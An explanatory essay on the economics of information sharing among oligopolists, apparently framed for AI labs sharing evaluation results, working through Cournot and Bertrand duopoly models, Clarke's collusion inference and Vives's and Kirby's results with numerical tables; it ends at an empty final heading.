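# Information sharing among oligopolists: when it helps or harms firms and the public, and what that means for AI labs

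## The question and the two-firm example

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers. Each firm usually knows something its rivals do not, such as a forecast of next year's demand or its own production cost. Information sharing among oligopolists means exchanging such knowledge, either directly or through a trade association that collects figures from its members and distributes them. The firms still compete afterwards. Economists have studied since 1979 whether sharing benefits firms and their customers. It can help or harm either group, depending on the kind of competition, the kind of information and how closely the products substitute for one another. Currarini and Feri's *Information sharing in oligopoly* explains that the question also matters to regulators, because it bears on whether evidence that competitors exchange data is also evidence that they collude.

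The question also arises for frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. A lab learns a good deal from capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things. Whether a lab should share the results with its competitors is a question about information sharing in a concentrated market.

### Why more information can hurt

Someone who decides alone cannot lose by learning something for free. A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore the forecast, so having it leaves her no worse off. David Blackwell made this precise in a 1953 theorem, which Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) restate in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*. Under the theorem, one source of information is at least as useful as another to every lone decision-maker exactly when the second is equivalent to the first with noise added.

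The argument fails with two or more players, because the others react. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game they credit to Bassan and colleagues. A card is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses the colour aloud, then Ben guesses. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they name different colours, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, Ben does best to contradict Ann, and each expects $3. When both know it, both name the true colour and each gets $2. Both would do better guessing blind, but neither can credibly promise to ignore what they know.

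The same payoffs settle the two cases in between, where only one player learns the colour and both know who has learned it.

| Who learns the colour | Ann expects | Ben expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $3 | $3 |
| Ann only | $2 | $2 |
| Ben only | $1 | $4 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |

If only Ben knows, he agrees with Ann when she is right and takes the $6 when she is wrong, so his information costs her $2. If only Ann knows, Ben copies her, and her own information costs her $1. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) report that Esther Gal-Or showed the same effect in a market, where a firm that moves first may be worse off with information that its follower can infer.

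Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, use a market example in which one firm learns its rival's action. In a numerical version, two firms produce the same good at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm instead sees the other's output before choosing, the firm that moves first (the leader) raises its output to 6. The follower's best reply is 3, the price drops to 3, and the leader earns 18 while the follower earns 9. Seeing the leader's output lowers the follower's profit by 7, while buyers pay less. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that, generically, every game allows some small change that gives a player more information but a lower payoff, unless the changes considered are restricted in advance.

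Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games, when the comparison should be made within one larger game of incomplete information. In that larger game, a player who alone receives finer information cannot end up worse off. In the card game, for instance, if Ann learned the colour in secret, Ben would go on contradicting her and she would collect $6 every time. She is worse off in the original example because Ben knows that she knows the colour. Neyman's argument has little bearing on firms that exchange data, though, because every party to an agreement knows that it exists.

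More information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1999), in *A Class of Games with Positive Value of Information*, found that the same is true of games where, given the information, one combination of payoffs is best for everybody. Oligopoly is neither kind of game, because rivals can raise or lower their joint profit and still disagree about how to divide it.

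### The terms, with everyday examples

Under quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce and the market sets the price. For example, fishing crews decide how much to land, and an auction sets the price. Under price competition, or Bertrand competition, each firm chooses its price and customers decide how much to buy from each, as with two cafés on the same square. Firms that set their own prices can still fit the quantity model. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that if firms first fix their production and then compete on price, the outcome under mild assumptions about demand is the same as under quantity competition. A baker who bakes the day's bread before opening is therefore closer to the quantity model than to the price model.

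Substitutability, written γ, measures how close two products are, from 0 for unrelated goods (bread and umbrellas) to 1 for identical ones (two brands of table salt), with tea and coffee somewhere in between. Actions are strategic substitutes if a rival's increase makes a firm want to do less. For example, when one boat lands a big catch, the price falls and the next skipper has less reason to keep fishing. Actions are strategic complements if a rival's increase makes a firm want to do more, as when one café raises its prices and the other can then raise its own.

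An unknown has a common value if it is the same for every firm, like the weather for all the ice-cream vans at a street fair. It has a private value if it differs from firm to firm, like each van's next repair bill. A signal is a firm's own, possibly noisy, observation of the unknown, such as a driver's look at the morning sky. A signal's precision is how closely it tracks the truth, expressed as a weight g between 0 and 1. Suppose you expect 20 degrees and an imprecise thermometer reads 26. With g = 1/2, you would move your estimate halfway, to 23. For a perfect thermometer g would be 1, and for a broken one it would be 0.

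Sharing can take the form of unilateral disclosure, where a driver posts her forecast on the windscreen whatever the others do, or a pooling agreement, where drivers run a group chat open only to those who post their own forecasts. The difference matters because a firm that withholds its information can still see what its rivals disclose unilaterally, but not what they pool.

The rival-information effect is the gain or loss to a firm when its rivals become better informed. If a skipper tells the whole harbour that buyers will be plentiful tomorrow, every boat lands more fish, and the resulting change in her own takings is the rival-information effect. The output-adjustment effect is the change in surplus that arises because better information makes output follow demand or cost more or less closely. For example, a baker who hears of a fair and bakes extra loaves for it increases surplus. Consumer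 surplus is the sum of all buyers' gains, such as the $2 gained by someone who would pay $5 for an ice cream and gets it for $3. Total surplus also includes the firms' profits.

### The two-firm market

Firm i sells quantity q_i and firm j sells q_j. The price of firm i's product is

p_i = a − q_i − γq_j

and production costs nothing. (A known, constant unit cost would only lower a.) This demand comes from a buyer whose benefit from the two goods, in money, is a(q_i + q_j) − (q_i² + q_j² + 2γq_iq_j)/2 and who buys each good until the last unit is worth its price. Amir, Erickson and Jin (2015), in *On the microeconomic foundations of linear demand for differentiated products*, show that linear demand has a foundation of this sort only if the benefit function is strictly concave, roughly that no bundle of goods escapes diminishing returns. With two goods, any γ from 0 up to but not including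 1 passes. For price competition one solves the two equations for quantities:

q_i = [(1 − γ)a − p_i + γp_j] / (1 − γ²)

At γ = 1 the formula breaks down, since buyers of identical goods all go to the cheaper seller.

Let a = m + θ, where m is average demand, which everybody knows, and θ is a random departure from it with mean 0 and variance 1. Each firm receives a signal s_i = θ + noise, where the noise also has variance 1 and is independent across firms. The firm's best estimate of θ is its signal multiplied by a weight g. *Aggregation of information in simple market mechanisms* (Vives, 2007) gives the general rule for this weight, which is the precision of the noise (one over its variance) divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of θ. Here g = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, so the firm's best estimate of θ is half its signal, which is also its best guess at the rival's signal. If the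 two firms exchange signals, each can use their average, whose noise has variance 1/2, and the weight rises to 2/3. When the unknown is a cost, the cost replaces θ and has the same variance.

This rule for estimates is exact when θ and the noise are normally distributed. The normal distribution has no upper or lower bound, so it allows occasional negative prices. Vives notes that one can make these rare by the choice of parameters, or use bounded distributions that keep estimates linear.

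The firms first commit to sharing or not sharing their signals. Then they receive the signals, share them if they promised to, and set their quantities or prices. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, set up the problem as a game with this order of moves, and most of the literature follows it. If firms instead decided after seeing their signals, the decision itself would reveal information. A firm with low costs would want its rivals to know, so not sharing would suggest high costs. A firm that commits beforehand considers the average effect of sharing over every signal it might receive, so its choice reveals nothing about the signal it later gets.

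Under quantity competition, a firm's most profitable output is half of its estimate of a, minus γ/2 times the output it expects from its rival. Averaged over all possible signals, this rule gives a mean output of m/(2 + γ), no matter how much the firms know. In Currarini and Feri's general solution, each firm's action is likewise a constant plus multiples of the signals it sees, and the constant does not depend on who shares with whom. A firm that chooses its best output expects a profit equal to that output squared. Its average profit is therefore the square of mean output plus the variance of output, and information can change only the variance. Under price competition, the mean price is (1 − γ)m/(2 − γ), again no matter how much the firms know. Total surplus is quadratic in demand and output, so it too is the sum of a part that depends on m, which information does not change, and a part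 that depends on variances.

From here on, the profit and surplus figures include only the second part. A profit of 0 means a firm earns what it would earn if demand were always at its average.

### One firm alone

Without the rival, demand is q = a − p. If m = 10 and a is 11 or 9 with equal chance, θ has a variance of 1.

If the firm sets quantity and knows only average demand, it always produces 5, and the price is 6 when demand is strong and 4 when it is weak. Its revenue is 30 or 20, which averages 25. If it knows demand in advance, it produces 5.5 in the strong case and 4.5 in the weak one, and the price equals the quantity in each case. Its average revenue is then 25.25, a gain of 0.25. If the firm instead sets its price and knows only average demand, it charges 5 and sells 6 or 4, so its average revenue is also 25. If it knows demand in advance, it charges 5.5 or 4.5, sells the same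 amounts as the informed quantity-setter, and again gains 0.25.

So which of the two the firm sets makes no difference to the firm, but it does matter to the public. Let b be the number of units by which output rises when demand rises by one unit. The price then rises by 1 − b, so the part of profit that depends on the variance is b(1 − b) times the variance. Consumer surplus is half the square of output, so the corresponding part is b²/2 times the variance.

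| Firm | b | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity-setter, average only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quantity-setter, full information | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Price-setter, average only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Price-setter, full information | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

An uninformed quantity-setter's output stays the same whatever demand turns out to be. With information, its output moves by half as much as demand, and both the firm and its buyers gain. An uninformed price-setter's output already moves one for one with demand, because the firm keeps its price fixed and serves everyone who wants to buy. No other output response would give a higher total surplus, since the good costs nothing to make. Once informed, the firm raises its price when demand is strong and cuts it when demand is weak, so its output moves by only half as much as demand.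 The firm gains 0.25, but consumers lose 0.375, so total surplus falls by 0.125. The output-adjustment effect is therefore negative here, whereas it is positive for the quantity-setter.

The effects of partial information are proportional to the signal's weight, g. A signal raises a monopolist's profit by g/4, whether the firm sets quantity or price. It raises total surplus by 3g/8 if the firm sets quantity and lowers it by g/8 if the firm sets price. In the two-firm example, a single signal, with weight 1/2, therefore gives half of the full-information effects, and a pooled pair of signals, with weight 2/3, gives two thirds of them.

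For a two-firm market with uncertain demand, Vives's *Duopoly information equilibrium* also finds that the social value of information is positive under quantity competition and negative under price competition. Having a rival introduces the rival-information effect, which can make a firm unwilling to share at all. Raith (1996) later showed that a few simple principles determine when a firm is willing to share.

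## 1979–1985: quantity-setting firms lose by pooling demand information

Competing firms sometimes commission a market survey together and split the bill. Ponssard (1979), in *The Strategic Role of Information on the Demand Function*, found that a survey's value to a firm drops sharply as more firms learn its result, and that this loss can exceed what the firm saves by sharing the fee.

In this model a firm either knows demand exactly or knows only its average. With two firms and identical products (γ = 1), the price is a − q_1 − q_2. If only firm 1 knows θ, the departure of demand from its average, firm 2 still produces its usual m/3. Firm 1 then responds to θ as a monopolist would, producing an extra θ/2, and its average profit rises by 0.25. If both firms know θ, each produces an extra θ/3 and its average profit rises by only 0.111. Hauk and Hurkens (1996) work out both cases in *Secret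 Information Acquisition in Cournot Markets* and report Ponssard's finding that an uninformed firm earns the same average profit however many of its rivals are informed. In a larger market, k informed firms each produce an extra θ/(k + 1).

| Firms that know θ | Gain to each of them | Gain to consumers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.281 |

Suppose the survey costs c. A firm that buys it alone nets 0.25 − c, and a firm that splits it with its rival nets 0.111 − c/2. Splitting is better only if c exceeds 0.278, but then the survey is not worth buying either way. The exception is when c is below 0.111, because the rival would have bought its own copy anyway. Splitting the bill then saves each firm half the fee at no loss.

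Hauk and Hurkens refute Ponssard's further claim that it makes no difference whether a firm buys its survey openly or in secret. If firm 1 already knows θ, firm 2 gains 0.111 by learning it openly but only 0.0625 by learning it in secret. In the open case, firm 1 sees that it faces an informed competitor and cuts its response from θ/2 to θ/3. So a firm in this market wants its rival to know that it is well informed, but not to know what it has learned.

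### What a firm believes about its rival's signal

Real surveys are imprecise, and two firms' surveys may differ. In *Fulfilled Expectations Cournot Duopoly with Information Acquisition and Release*, Novshek and Sonnenschein (1982) studied two firms with noisy signals of demand and concluded that they would be indifferent between sharing everything and sharing nothing.

Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*, traced this result to a shortcut Novshek and Sonnenschein took to solve their model. They assumed that each firm believes its rival's signal is the same as its own. Clarke, who credits the proof to Vives, pointed out that this belief is correct only if the signals contain no noise. In that case both firms already know demand exactly, so they have nothing to tell each other and are indifferent between sharing and not sharing.

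Clarke assumed normal distributions and worked out the correct beliefs. In the two-firm example, firm 1's best estimate of both θ and s_2 is gs_1. If g = 1/2 and firm 1's signal is 2, it should expect firm 2's signal to be 1. A firm with good news should therefore expect its rival to have less good news.

With γ = 1, firm 1's most profitable output is

q_1 = ½(m + gs_1 − expected q_2)

Now try a rule under which each firm produces its mean output, m/3, plus some multiple B of its estimate:

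q_i = m/3 + Bgs_i

If firm 2 follows this rule, firm 1 expects q_2 to be m/3 + Bg(gs_1). Put this into the first equation. The terms in m cancel, and the terms in gs_1 leave

B = ½(1 − Bg), so B = 1/(2 + g)

With g = 1/2, B is 0.4. A firm with a signal of 2 produces 0.4 more than usual and expects its rival to produce only 0.2 more. If it believed, as in Novshek and Sonnenschein's model, that its rival had the same estimate, it would expect the rival to match its increase, and B would be 1/3. The correct belief makes each firm respond more strongly to its signal, because it expects a smaller response from its rival.

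### Profits with and without pooling

The profit that a firm owes to its information is the variance of its output. The estimate gs_i has variance g, so a firm that keeps its signal private earns

B²g = g/(2 + g)² = 0.5/6.25 = 0.0800

If the firms pool, both see the average of the two signals, and the weight on that average is G = 2g/(1 + g), which is 2/3 here. Each firm now knows exactly what its rival will do. The rival does match it, B falls to 1/3, and each firm earns

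G/9 = 0.0741

Consumer surplus is half the average square of total output, and it rises.

| | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signals private | 0.0800 | 0.1200 | 0.2800 |
| Signals pooled | 0.0741 | 0.1481 | 0.2963 |

The value of g does not affect the direction of the change. Subtracting one profit formula from the other gives a loss per firm of

g(1 − g)(1 + 2g) / [9(1 + g)(2 + g)²]

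which is positive whenever g lies strictly between 0 and 1. It is zero at g = 0, where the signals are worthless, and at g = 1, which is Novshek and Sonnenschein's case.

Pooling gives each firm a better estimate of demand but lowers its profit. The reason is easiest to see in the firms' output, so the next table shows how far each firm's output departs from its usual level for three pairs of signals.

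| Signals of firms 1 and 2 | Outputs if private | Outputs if pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | +0.40 and +0.40 | +0.44 and +0.44 |
| 2 and 0 | +0.40 and 0 | +0.22 and +0.22 |
| 2 and −2 | +0.40 and −0.40 | 0 and 0 |

When signals are private, a firm that expands on good news often expands alone and sells its extra units at a price its rival has not pushed down. Once the signals are pooled, the firms always expand and contract together, so each sells its extra units at a price the other has also pushed down. Buyers benefit because total output follows demand more closely. When demand rises by one unit, total output rises on average by 0.40 with private signals and by 0.44 with pooled ones.

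Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, splits the effect of pooling on a firm's profit into three parts, and the two-firm example shows their sizes. If only firm 1's signal becomes as precise as the pooled average, firm 1's profit rises from 0.0800 to 0.1116. If firm 2's signal then becomes equally precise, with separate noise, firm 1's profit falls to 0.0938. If both firms then receive the same signal, so that their errors coincide, firm 1's profit falls to 0.0741. The second and third steps each remove a little over half of the gain from the first.

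### Firms with unequal information

Clarke also allowed one firm to have better information than the other. As long as both firms keep their signals private, a more precise signal raises the profit of the firm that has it and lowers its rival's. So a poorly informed firm may well want to pool, but its better-informed rival then refuses. Clarke found no combination of precisions at which both firms gain from pooling, and extended the result to any number of firms.

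The poorly informed firm can almost never afford to buy the information, because pooling nearly always reduces the industry's total profit. The exceptions require an industry of two firms, one with a g above 0.96 and the other with a g above 0.57. Suppose firm 1 knows demand exactly and firm 2 has g = 0.6. Without pooling, they earn 0.1696 and 0.0519. With pooling, each earns 0.1111, so firm 2 gains 0.0592 and firm 1 loses 0.0584. Firm 2 could compensate firm 1 and keep 0.0008. Clarke found that pooling never raises industry profit when there are three or more firms.

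### Disclosure without an agreement

Clarke's firms exchange signals under a pooling agreement, whereas Gal-Or and Li studied firms that each decide alone whether to disclose. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that no sharing is the unique Nash equilibrium (a situation in which no firm would gain by changing its own choice), whatever the correlation between the firms' signals. Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, reached the same conclusion for any number of firms with equally precise signals. In Li's model, each firm commits in advance to how much of its data it will release, and an outside agency passes the data on. If firms must release all their data or none, releasing none is the only equilibrium. If they can release any fraction, it is the only equilibrium in which all firms act alike. Li's result requires estimates that are linear in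 the signals but not normal distributions, so it also covers distributions under which demand can never turn negative.

In the two-firm example the profits are as follows, with firm 1's first in each pair.

| | Firm 2 conceals | Firm 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.0800, 0.0800 | 0.0972, 0.0556 |
| Firm 1 discloses | 0.0556, 0.0972 | 0.0741, 0.0741 |

Whatever firm 2 does, firm 1 earns more by concealing. The difference between the top-left and bottom-left cells is the rival-information effect. Firm 1 learns nothing new in either, so its profit falls by 0.0244 only because firm 2 can now see its signal. The firms are also jointly better off concealing, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would conceal although both would prefer to share.

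The size of the loss depends on the industry's total information. Li showed that as this total grows, for example through more accurate signals, the market with private signals approaches the market with pooled ones. In the two-firm example, pooling costs each firm 7.4 per cent of the profit it earns from its signal when g is 0.5, and 0.2 per cent when g is 0.99. Li treats Novshek and Sonnenschein's indifference result as a good approximation when signals are accurate.

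The other way is through more firms. With signals as imprecise as those in the example, total surplus develops like this:

| Number of firms | Private signals | Pooled signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2800 | 0.2963 |
| 10 | 0.4438 | 0.4508 |
| 100 | 0.4949 | 0.4950 |

Palfrey (1985), in *Uncertainty Resolution, Private Information Aggregation and the Cournot Competitive Limit*, showed that, under fairly general conditions, the price in a market with many firms settles at the competitive level, as if the firms had shared all they knew. Vives (1988), in *Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets*, narrowed the claim. Large quantity-setting markets do not use information efficiently, except possibly when unit costs are constant. When a firm's unit cost rises with output, it stops expanding sooner, so the cautious responses of many badly informed firms no longer add up to the right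 total. The many-firm limit is of little use for oligopolies, which have few firms by definition.

### From pooling to collusion

Trade associations collect and circulate their members' figures, which is puzzling if competing firms never all gain by pooling. Clarke inferred that the members must be colluding by restricting output together to keep the price up. Clarke argued that if every firm in an industry pools its information and no firm pays another for it, the pooling is *prima facie* evidence of illegal cooperation, which stands unless someone rebuts it.

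In Clarke's model, collusion makes pooling worthwhile, as the argument requires. Firms find it hard to divide a cartel's output if some believe that demand is shrinking by 5 per cent and others that it is growing by 20 per cent. Pooling removes the disagreement and makes cheating easier to detect. In the two-firm example, each firm earns 0.0833 if they pool and then act as one monopolist, against 0.0800 if they compete with private signals. Cartels should form most easily among firms with similar knowledge, because a much better informed firm would refuse an equal share.

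Society does best if firms pool their information and then compete, which they will not do voluntarily, and worst if they pool it and collude. Clarke thought the authorities could either promote the exchange of information while policing collusion much harder, or ban the exchange and accept the second-best outcome, in which firms compete with private signals.

The example's figures so far understate the harm from collusion because they leave out the part of total surplus that depends on average demand, m. Pooling alone does not change that part, but collusion reduces it by cutting average output. With m = 10, collusion lowers total surplus by 6.99 compared with pooling and competing, while pooling without collusion raises it by only 0.016. A ban is therefore better if the probability that the exchange would lead to full collusion is more than about one in 430. If demand were three times as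 variable, the threshold would be about one in 50. On these numbers, the case for a ban is strong wherever collusion is a realistic possibility.

Clarke's inference that firms that pool information are colluding is weaker than the case for caution, because it holds only if competing firms never gain from pooling. Kirby showed that they can gain if their costs rise steeply enough with output. Suppose producing q costs each firm dq². In the two-firm example, pooling raises profits once d exceeds 0.37, and at d = 1 it raises each firm's profit from 0.0494 to 0.0533. Steeply rising costs make it expensive to produce too much or too little, so a better estimate of demand is worth more. Consumers gain as well, and no firm wants to leave an agreement that is open only to those who contribute. Kirby surveyed 64 trade associations and found that 24 ran an information exchange, eight of which gave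 the totals to contributors only. Some of these associations could therefore be doing what they claim to do, without colluding. Vives showed within a year of Clarke's article that the inference also fails when the firms' products are different enough from each other.

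## 1984–1988: price competition and differentiated products reverse the result

Clarke's firms sell identical products and choose quantities. Vives's *Duopoly information equilibrium* keeps the uncertain demand that both firms face but lets the products differ and also considers firms that set prices. Each firm decides beforehand how much of its data to put into a pool that both can read, so disclosure is unilateral. If the products are substitutes, price-setters disclose everything and quantity-setters disclose nothing. Both choices are dominant strategies, meaning each is a firm's best choice whatever its rival does. If the products are complements, such as printers and ink, the results reverse.

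### Two firms that set prices

Take the two-firm market with γ = 0.5. Demand for firm i's product is then

q_i = (a/2 − p_i + p_j/2) / 0.75

and the firm's most profitable price is

p_i = ¼(estimate of a + expected p_j)

The method is the same as for quantities. If each firm charges its average price, m/3, plus some multiple C of its estimate of θ, the equation above gives

C = ¼(1 + Cg), so C = 1/(4 − g)

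With g = 1/2, C is 0.286. If the firms pool their signals, each knows that the other will charge the same price. Then C = ¼(1 + C), so C = 1/3, and the firms apply it to a better estimate, with a weight of 2/3.

A firm charging its best price, p_i, expects to sell p_i/0.75 units, so the profit from its information is the variance of its price divided by 0.75. This is C²g/0.75 = 0.0544 with private signals and (1/9)(2/3)/0.75 = 0.0988 with pooled signals. Pooling therefore raises this profit by about 80 per cent, whereas it lowered profits for Clarke's firms.

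The next table shows how far each price departs from its average for three pairs of signals.

| Signals of firms 1 and 2 | Prices if private | Prices if pooled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 and 2 | +0.29 and +0.29 | +0.44 and +0.44 |
| 2 and 0 | +0.29 and 0 | +0.22 and +0.22 |
| 2 and −2 | +0.29 and −0.29 | 0 and 0 |

A café owner who hears that a coach party is coming would like to charge more, but if the café next door has not heard, she raises her prices cautiously to avoid losing customers to it. If both owners know, both can raise their prices further. Sharing information makes firms move together whether they compete on price or quantity. This helps firms that set prices, because a rival's higher price sends customers their way, but hurts firms that set quantities, because a rival's extra output pushes down the price.

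The profits under unilateral disclosure are as follows, with firm 1's first in each pair.

| Price competition, γ = 0.5 | Firm 2 conceals | Firm 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.0544, 0.0544 | 0.0880, 0.0741 |
| Firm 1 discloses | 0.0741, 0.0880 | 0.0988, 0.0988 |

Firm 1 earns more by disclosing, whatever firm 2 does. If only firm 1 discloses, it learns nothing but still gains 0.0197, because firm 2's price now moves more closely with its own. This is the rival-information effect again, with the opposite sign. Firm 2 gains even more, 0.0335, but this doesn't give firm 1 a reason to withhold its information.

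### What price-setters' sharing does to buyers

Consumers lose when price-setters share, and usually they lose more than the firms gain.

| Price competition | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| γ = 0.5, private | 0.0544 | 0.5170 | 0.6259 |
| γ = 0.5, pooled | 0.0988 | 0.4198 | 0.6173 |
| γ = 0.9, private | 0.0110 | 0.4984 | 0.5203 |
| γ = 0.9, pooled | 0.0290 | 0.4654 | 0.5234 |

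At γ = 0.9 the products are close substitutes. Consumers still lose from pooling, but this time total surplus rises.

Vives (2006), in a chapter of the Swedish competition authority's conference volume *The Pros and Cons*, describes the two effects responsible. One is the output-adjustment effect, which is negative here for the same reason as for the single price-setting firm. At γ = 0.5 and with costless production, total surplus would be highest if each firm's output rose by 0.67 for each one-unit rise in demand. Output rises on average by 0.57 with private signals and by only 0.52 with pooled ones, because better-informed firms turn more of the extra demand into higher prices.

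Pooling's other effect is to make the two firms' outputs more equal. When signals are private, errors in them push the two prices apart, and buyers switch towards the cheaper product. Since buyers like variety, they would be better off with an even mix. Once the firms pool their signals, they charge the same price and this switching stops.

| Effect of pooling on total surplus | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 |
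| --- | --- | --- |
| Output follows demand less closely | −0.0290 | −0.0021 |
| Outputs of the two products become equal | +0.0204 | +0.0052 |
| Net change | −0.0086 | +0.0031 |

When products are close substitutes, competition keeps prices near cost whatever the firms know, so better information can do little harm through prices. Even a small price gap also sends many buyers from one product to the other. In the example, the net change turns positive when γ exceeds about 0.69. This threshold would be about 0.56 with very precise signals and 0.83 with very noisy ones. The result fits the finding in *Duopoly information equilibrium* that price-setters' decision to disclose may be best for society if their products are good substitutes.

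Price competition is more efficient overall than quantity competition, whether or not the firms share information. If m = 10 and γ = 0.5, the part of total surplus that depends on average demand is 59.3 under price competition and 56 under quantity competition. Firms, however, prefer quantity competition. Singh and Vives (1984), in *Price and Quantity Competition in a Differentiated Duopoly*, let each firm choose whether to offer customers a binding price or a binding quantity, and found that when the products are substitutes, each firm does best by choosing the quantity.

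### The prisoner's dilemma of quantity-setters

The firms now set quantities again, but their products are no longer identical (γ = 0.5). In general, a firm's profit is g/(2 + γg)² with private signals and G/(2 + γ)² with pooled ones, where G is the weight on the pooled average, 2/3 here.

| Quantity competition, γ = 0.5 | Firm 2 conceals | Firm 2 discloses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm 1 conceals | 0.0988, 0.0988 | 0.1217, 0.0800 |
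| Firm 1 discloses | 0.0800, 0.1217 | 0.1067, 0.1067 |

(That 0.0988 is also the profit of price-setters who pool is a coincidence.)

Concealing is still each firm's best choice whatever its rival does, but both firms would now earn more if both disclosed. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, which Clarke's firms did not. We can see what has changed by starting with two firms that conceal. Firm 1 first receives its rival's signal, and then gives away its own.

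| Change in firm 1's profit | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It receives firm 2's signal | +0.0172 | +0.0229 |
| It gives away its own signal | −0.0231 | −0.0150 |
| Net change | −0.0059 | +0.0079 |

When the products differ, a rival's extra output lowers the firm's own price by less, so the firm loses less by informing the rival. The rival's signal is still as informative about demand, and the firm can gain more from it.

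Consumers gain from pooling here too. At γ = 0.5, pooling raises consumer surplus from 0.1235 to 0.1600 and total surplus from 0.3210 to 0.3733. The firms would also be better off if they shared, but they don't share when they decide separately. According to *Duopoly information equilibrium*, quantity-setters with substitute products never make the decision about sharing that is best for society.

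A pooling agreement open only to contributors solves the problem by ruling out two of the four outcomes. Under unilateral disclosure, a firm can earn 0.1217 by reading its rival's signal while hiding its own, which leaves the rival with 0.0800. Under the agreement, each firm earns 0.1067 if they share and 0.0988 if they don't, so both prefer to share. Kirby attributes the difference between her conclusion and Vives's to this rule, since firms in Vives's model receive the pooled information even if they contribute nothing.

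The agreement has to bind firms before their signals arrive, and they have to report honestly. Kirby assumes both. She notes that firms might be able to check one another's reports at some cost, or that a single firm may find it hard to distort a total when many firms contribute to it. The second safeguard would help little with only two firms.

### How different the products must be

Pooling raises a quantity-setter's profit if G/(2 + γ)² exceeds g/(2 + γg)². For two firms with equally precise signals, this works out as follows:

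- If γ is below 2/3, pooling pays at every precision.
- If γ is between 2/3 and 2(√2 − 1), or about 0.83, it pays only if the signals are noisy enough.
- If γ is above 0.83, it never pays.

Kirby restates these limits from Vives's article and gives the formula for the cases in between. In the two-firm example, with g = 1/2, the threshold for γ is 0.73. At γ = 0.75, pooling pays only if g is below 0.39. A firm learns less from its rival's signal when its own is already precise. The only large effect of pooling is then to make the two firms' outputs move together, which lowers both firms' profits.

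These limits apply to two firms. Raith later showed, in a general model, that with more firms the products must be more different before pooling information is profitable.

For price-setters with substitute products there is no such threshold. Pooling always raises their profits, and they disclose even without an agreement.

### Complements swap the two cases

γ is negative when products are complements. If γ = −0.5, selling an extra printer raises the price buyers will pay for ink. When firms set prices for complementary products, those prices are strategic substitutes, not strategic complements. If printers become more expensive, fewer people need ink, and the ink firm does best to lower its price.

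Singh and Vives call the relation between price and quantity competition a duality. The equation for price in terms of quantities has the same form as the equation for quantity in terms of prices, except that γ changes sign and the constants differ. So setting prices for complements is, apart from scale, the same problem as setting quantities for substitutes. In the example, every profit figure with γ = −0.5 is three times the figure for the other kind of competition with γ = 0.5.

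| Profits of a firm | Both conceal | Both disclose | Only this firm discloses | Only the rival discloses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantities, γ = 0.5 | 0.0988 | 0.1067 | 0.0800 | 0.1217 |
| Prices, γ = −0.5 | 0.2963 | 0.3200 | 0.2400 | 0.3650 |
| Prices, γ = 0.5 | 0.0544 | 0.0988 | 0.0741 | 0.0880 |
| Quantities, γ = −0.5 | 0.1633 | 0.2963 | 0.2222 | 0.2639 |

The duality applies to the firms but not to their customers, whose surplus changes differently. With complements, the firms' separate decisions about whether to share are always best for society. Quantity-setters disclose, which raises total surplus from 0.4490 to 0.7407. Price-setters conceal, which avoids a fall in total surplus from 1.6296 to 1.5200.

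The price-setters' case depends on there being no pooling agreement, though. The second row of the table shows another prisoner's dilemma, in which two price-setters with complementary products would each gain 0.0237 by escaping. A contributors-only pool would let them escape at the public's expense, whereas the same kind of pool helps both firms and consumers when quantity-setters face a prisoner's dilemma.

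### Steeply rising costs

Kirby's firms sell identical products, so it is not obvious why their results should resemble Vives's. The reason lies in the profit function. If producing q costs dq², firm 1 earns

(a − q_1 − q_2)q_1 − dq_1² = (a − (1 + d)q_1 − q_2)q_1

Now measure output in smaller units, so that x = (1 + d)q. The profit becomes

(a − x_1 − x_2/(1 + d)) × x_1/(1 + d)

This equals the profit of a quantity-setter with a differentiated product and γ = 1/(1 + d), divided by 1 + d. A cost coefficient of d = 1 therefore corresponds to γ = 0.5, and Kirby's profits at d = 1 (0.0494 without pooling and 0.0533 with it) are half the differentiated-product profits of 0.0988 and 0.1067. Her threshold of d = 0.37 likewise corresponds to the threshold of γ = 0.73.

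The economic reason is similar. A firm whose unit cost rises quickly with output, like a firm with a distinctive product, does little to offset changes in its rival's output. Such firms care more about judging demand correctly than about what their rivals know.

Kirby's and Vives's markets differ for buyers but not for firms. In Kirby's, the products are identical and buyers care only about total output, while in Vives's they also value variety. Consumers gain from pooling information in both markets, as long as firms set quantities.

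Kirby tested whether the profits from sharing would attract new firms until the benefit disappeared. The model adds a fixed cost of entry and lets firms enter until profits fall to zero. In one example with steep costs, the market then has room for about 5.92 firms if they share information and 5.88 if they do not (the model treats the number of firms as continuous). Some gain therefore remains after entry, in the form of slightly more firms, but it is tiny in this example.

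### What remains of Clarke's inference

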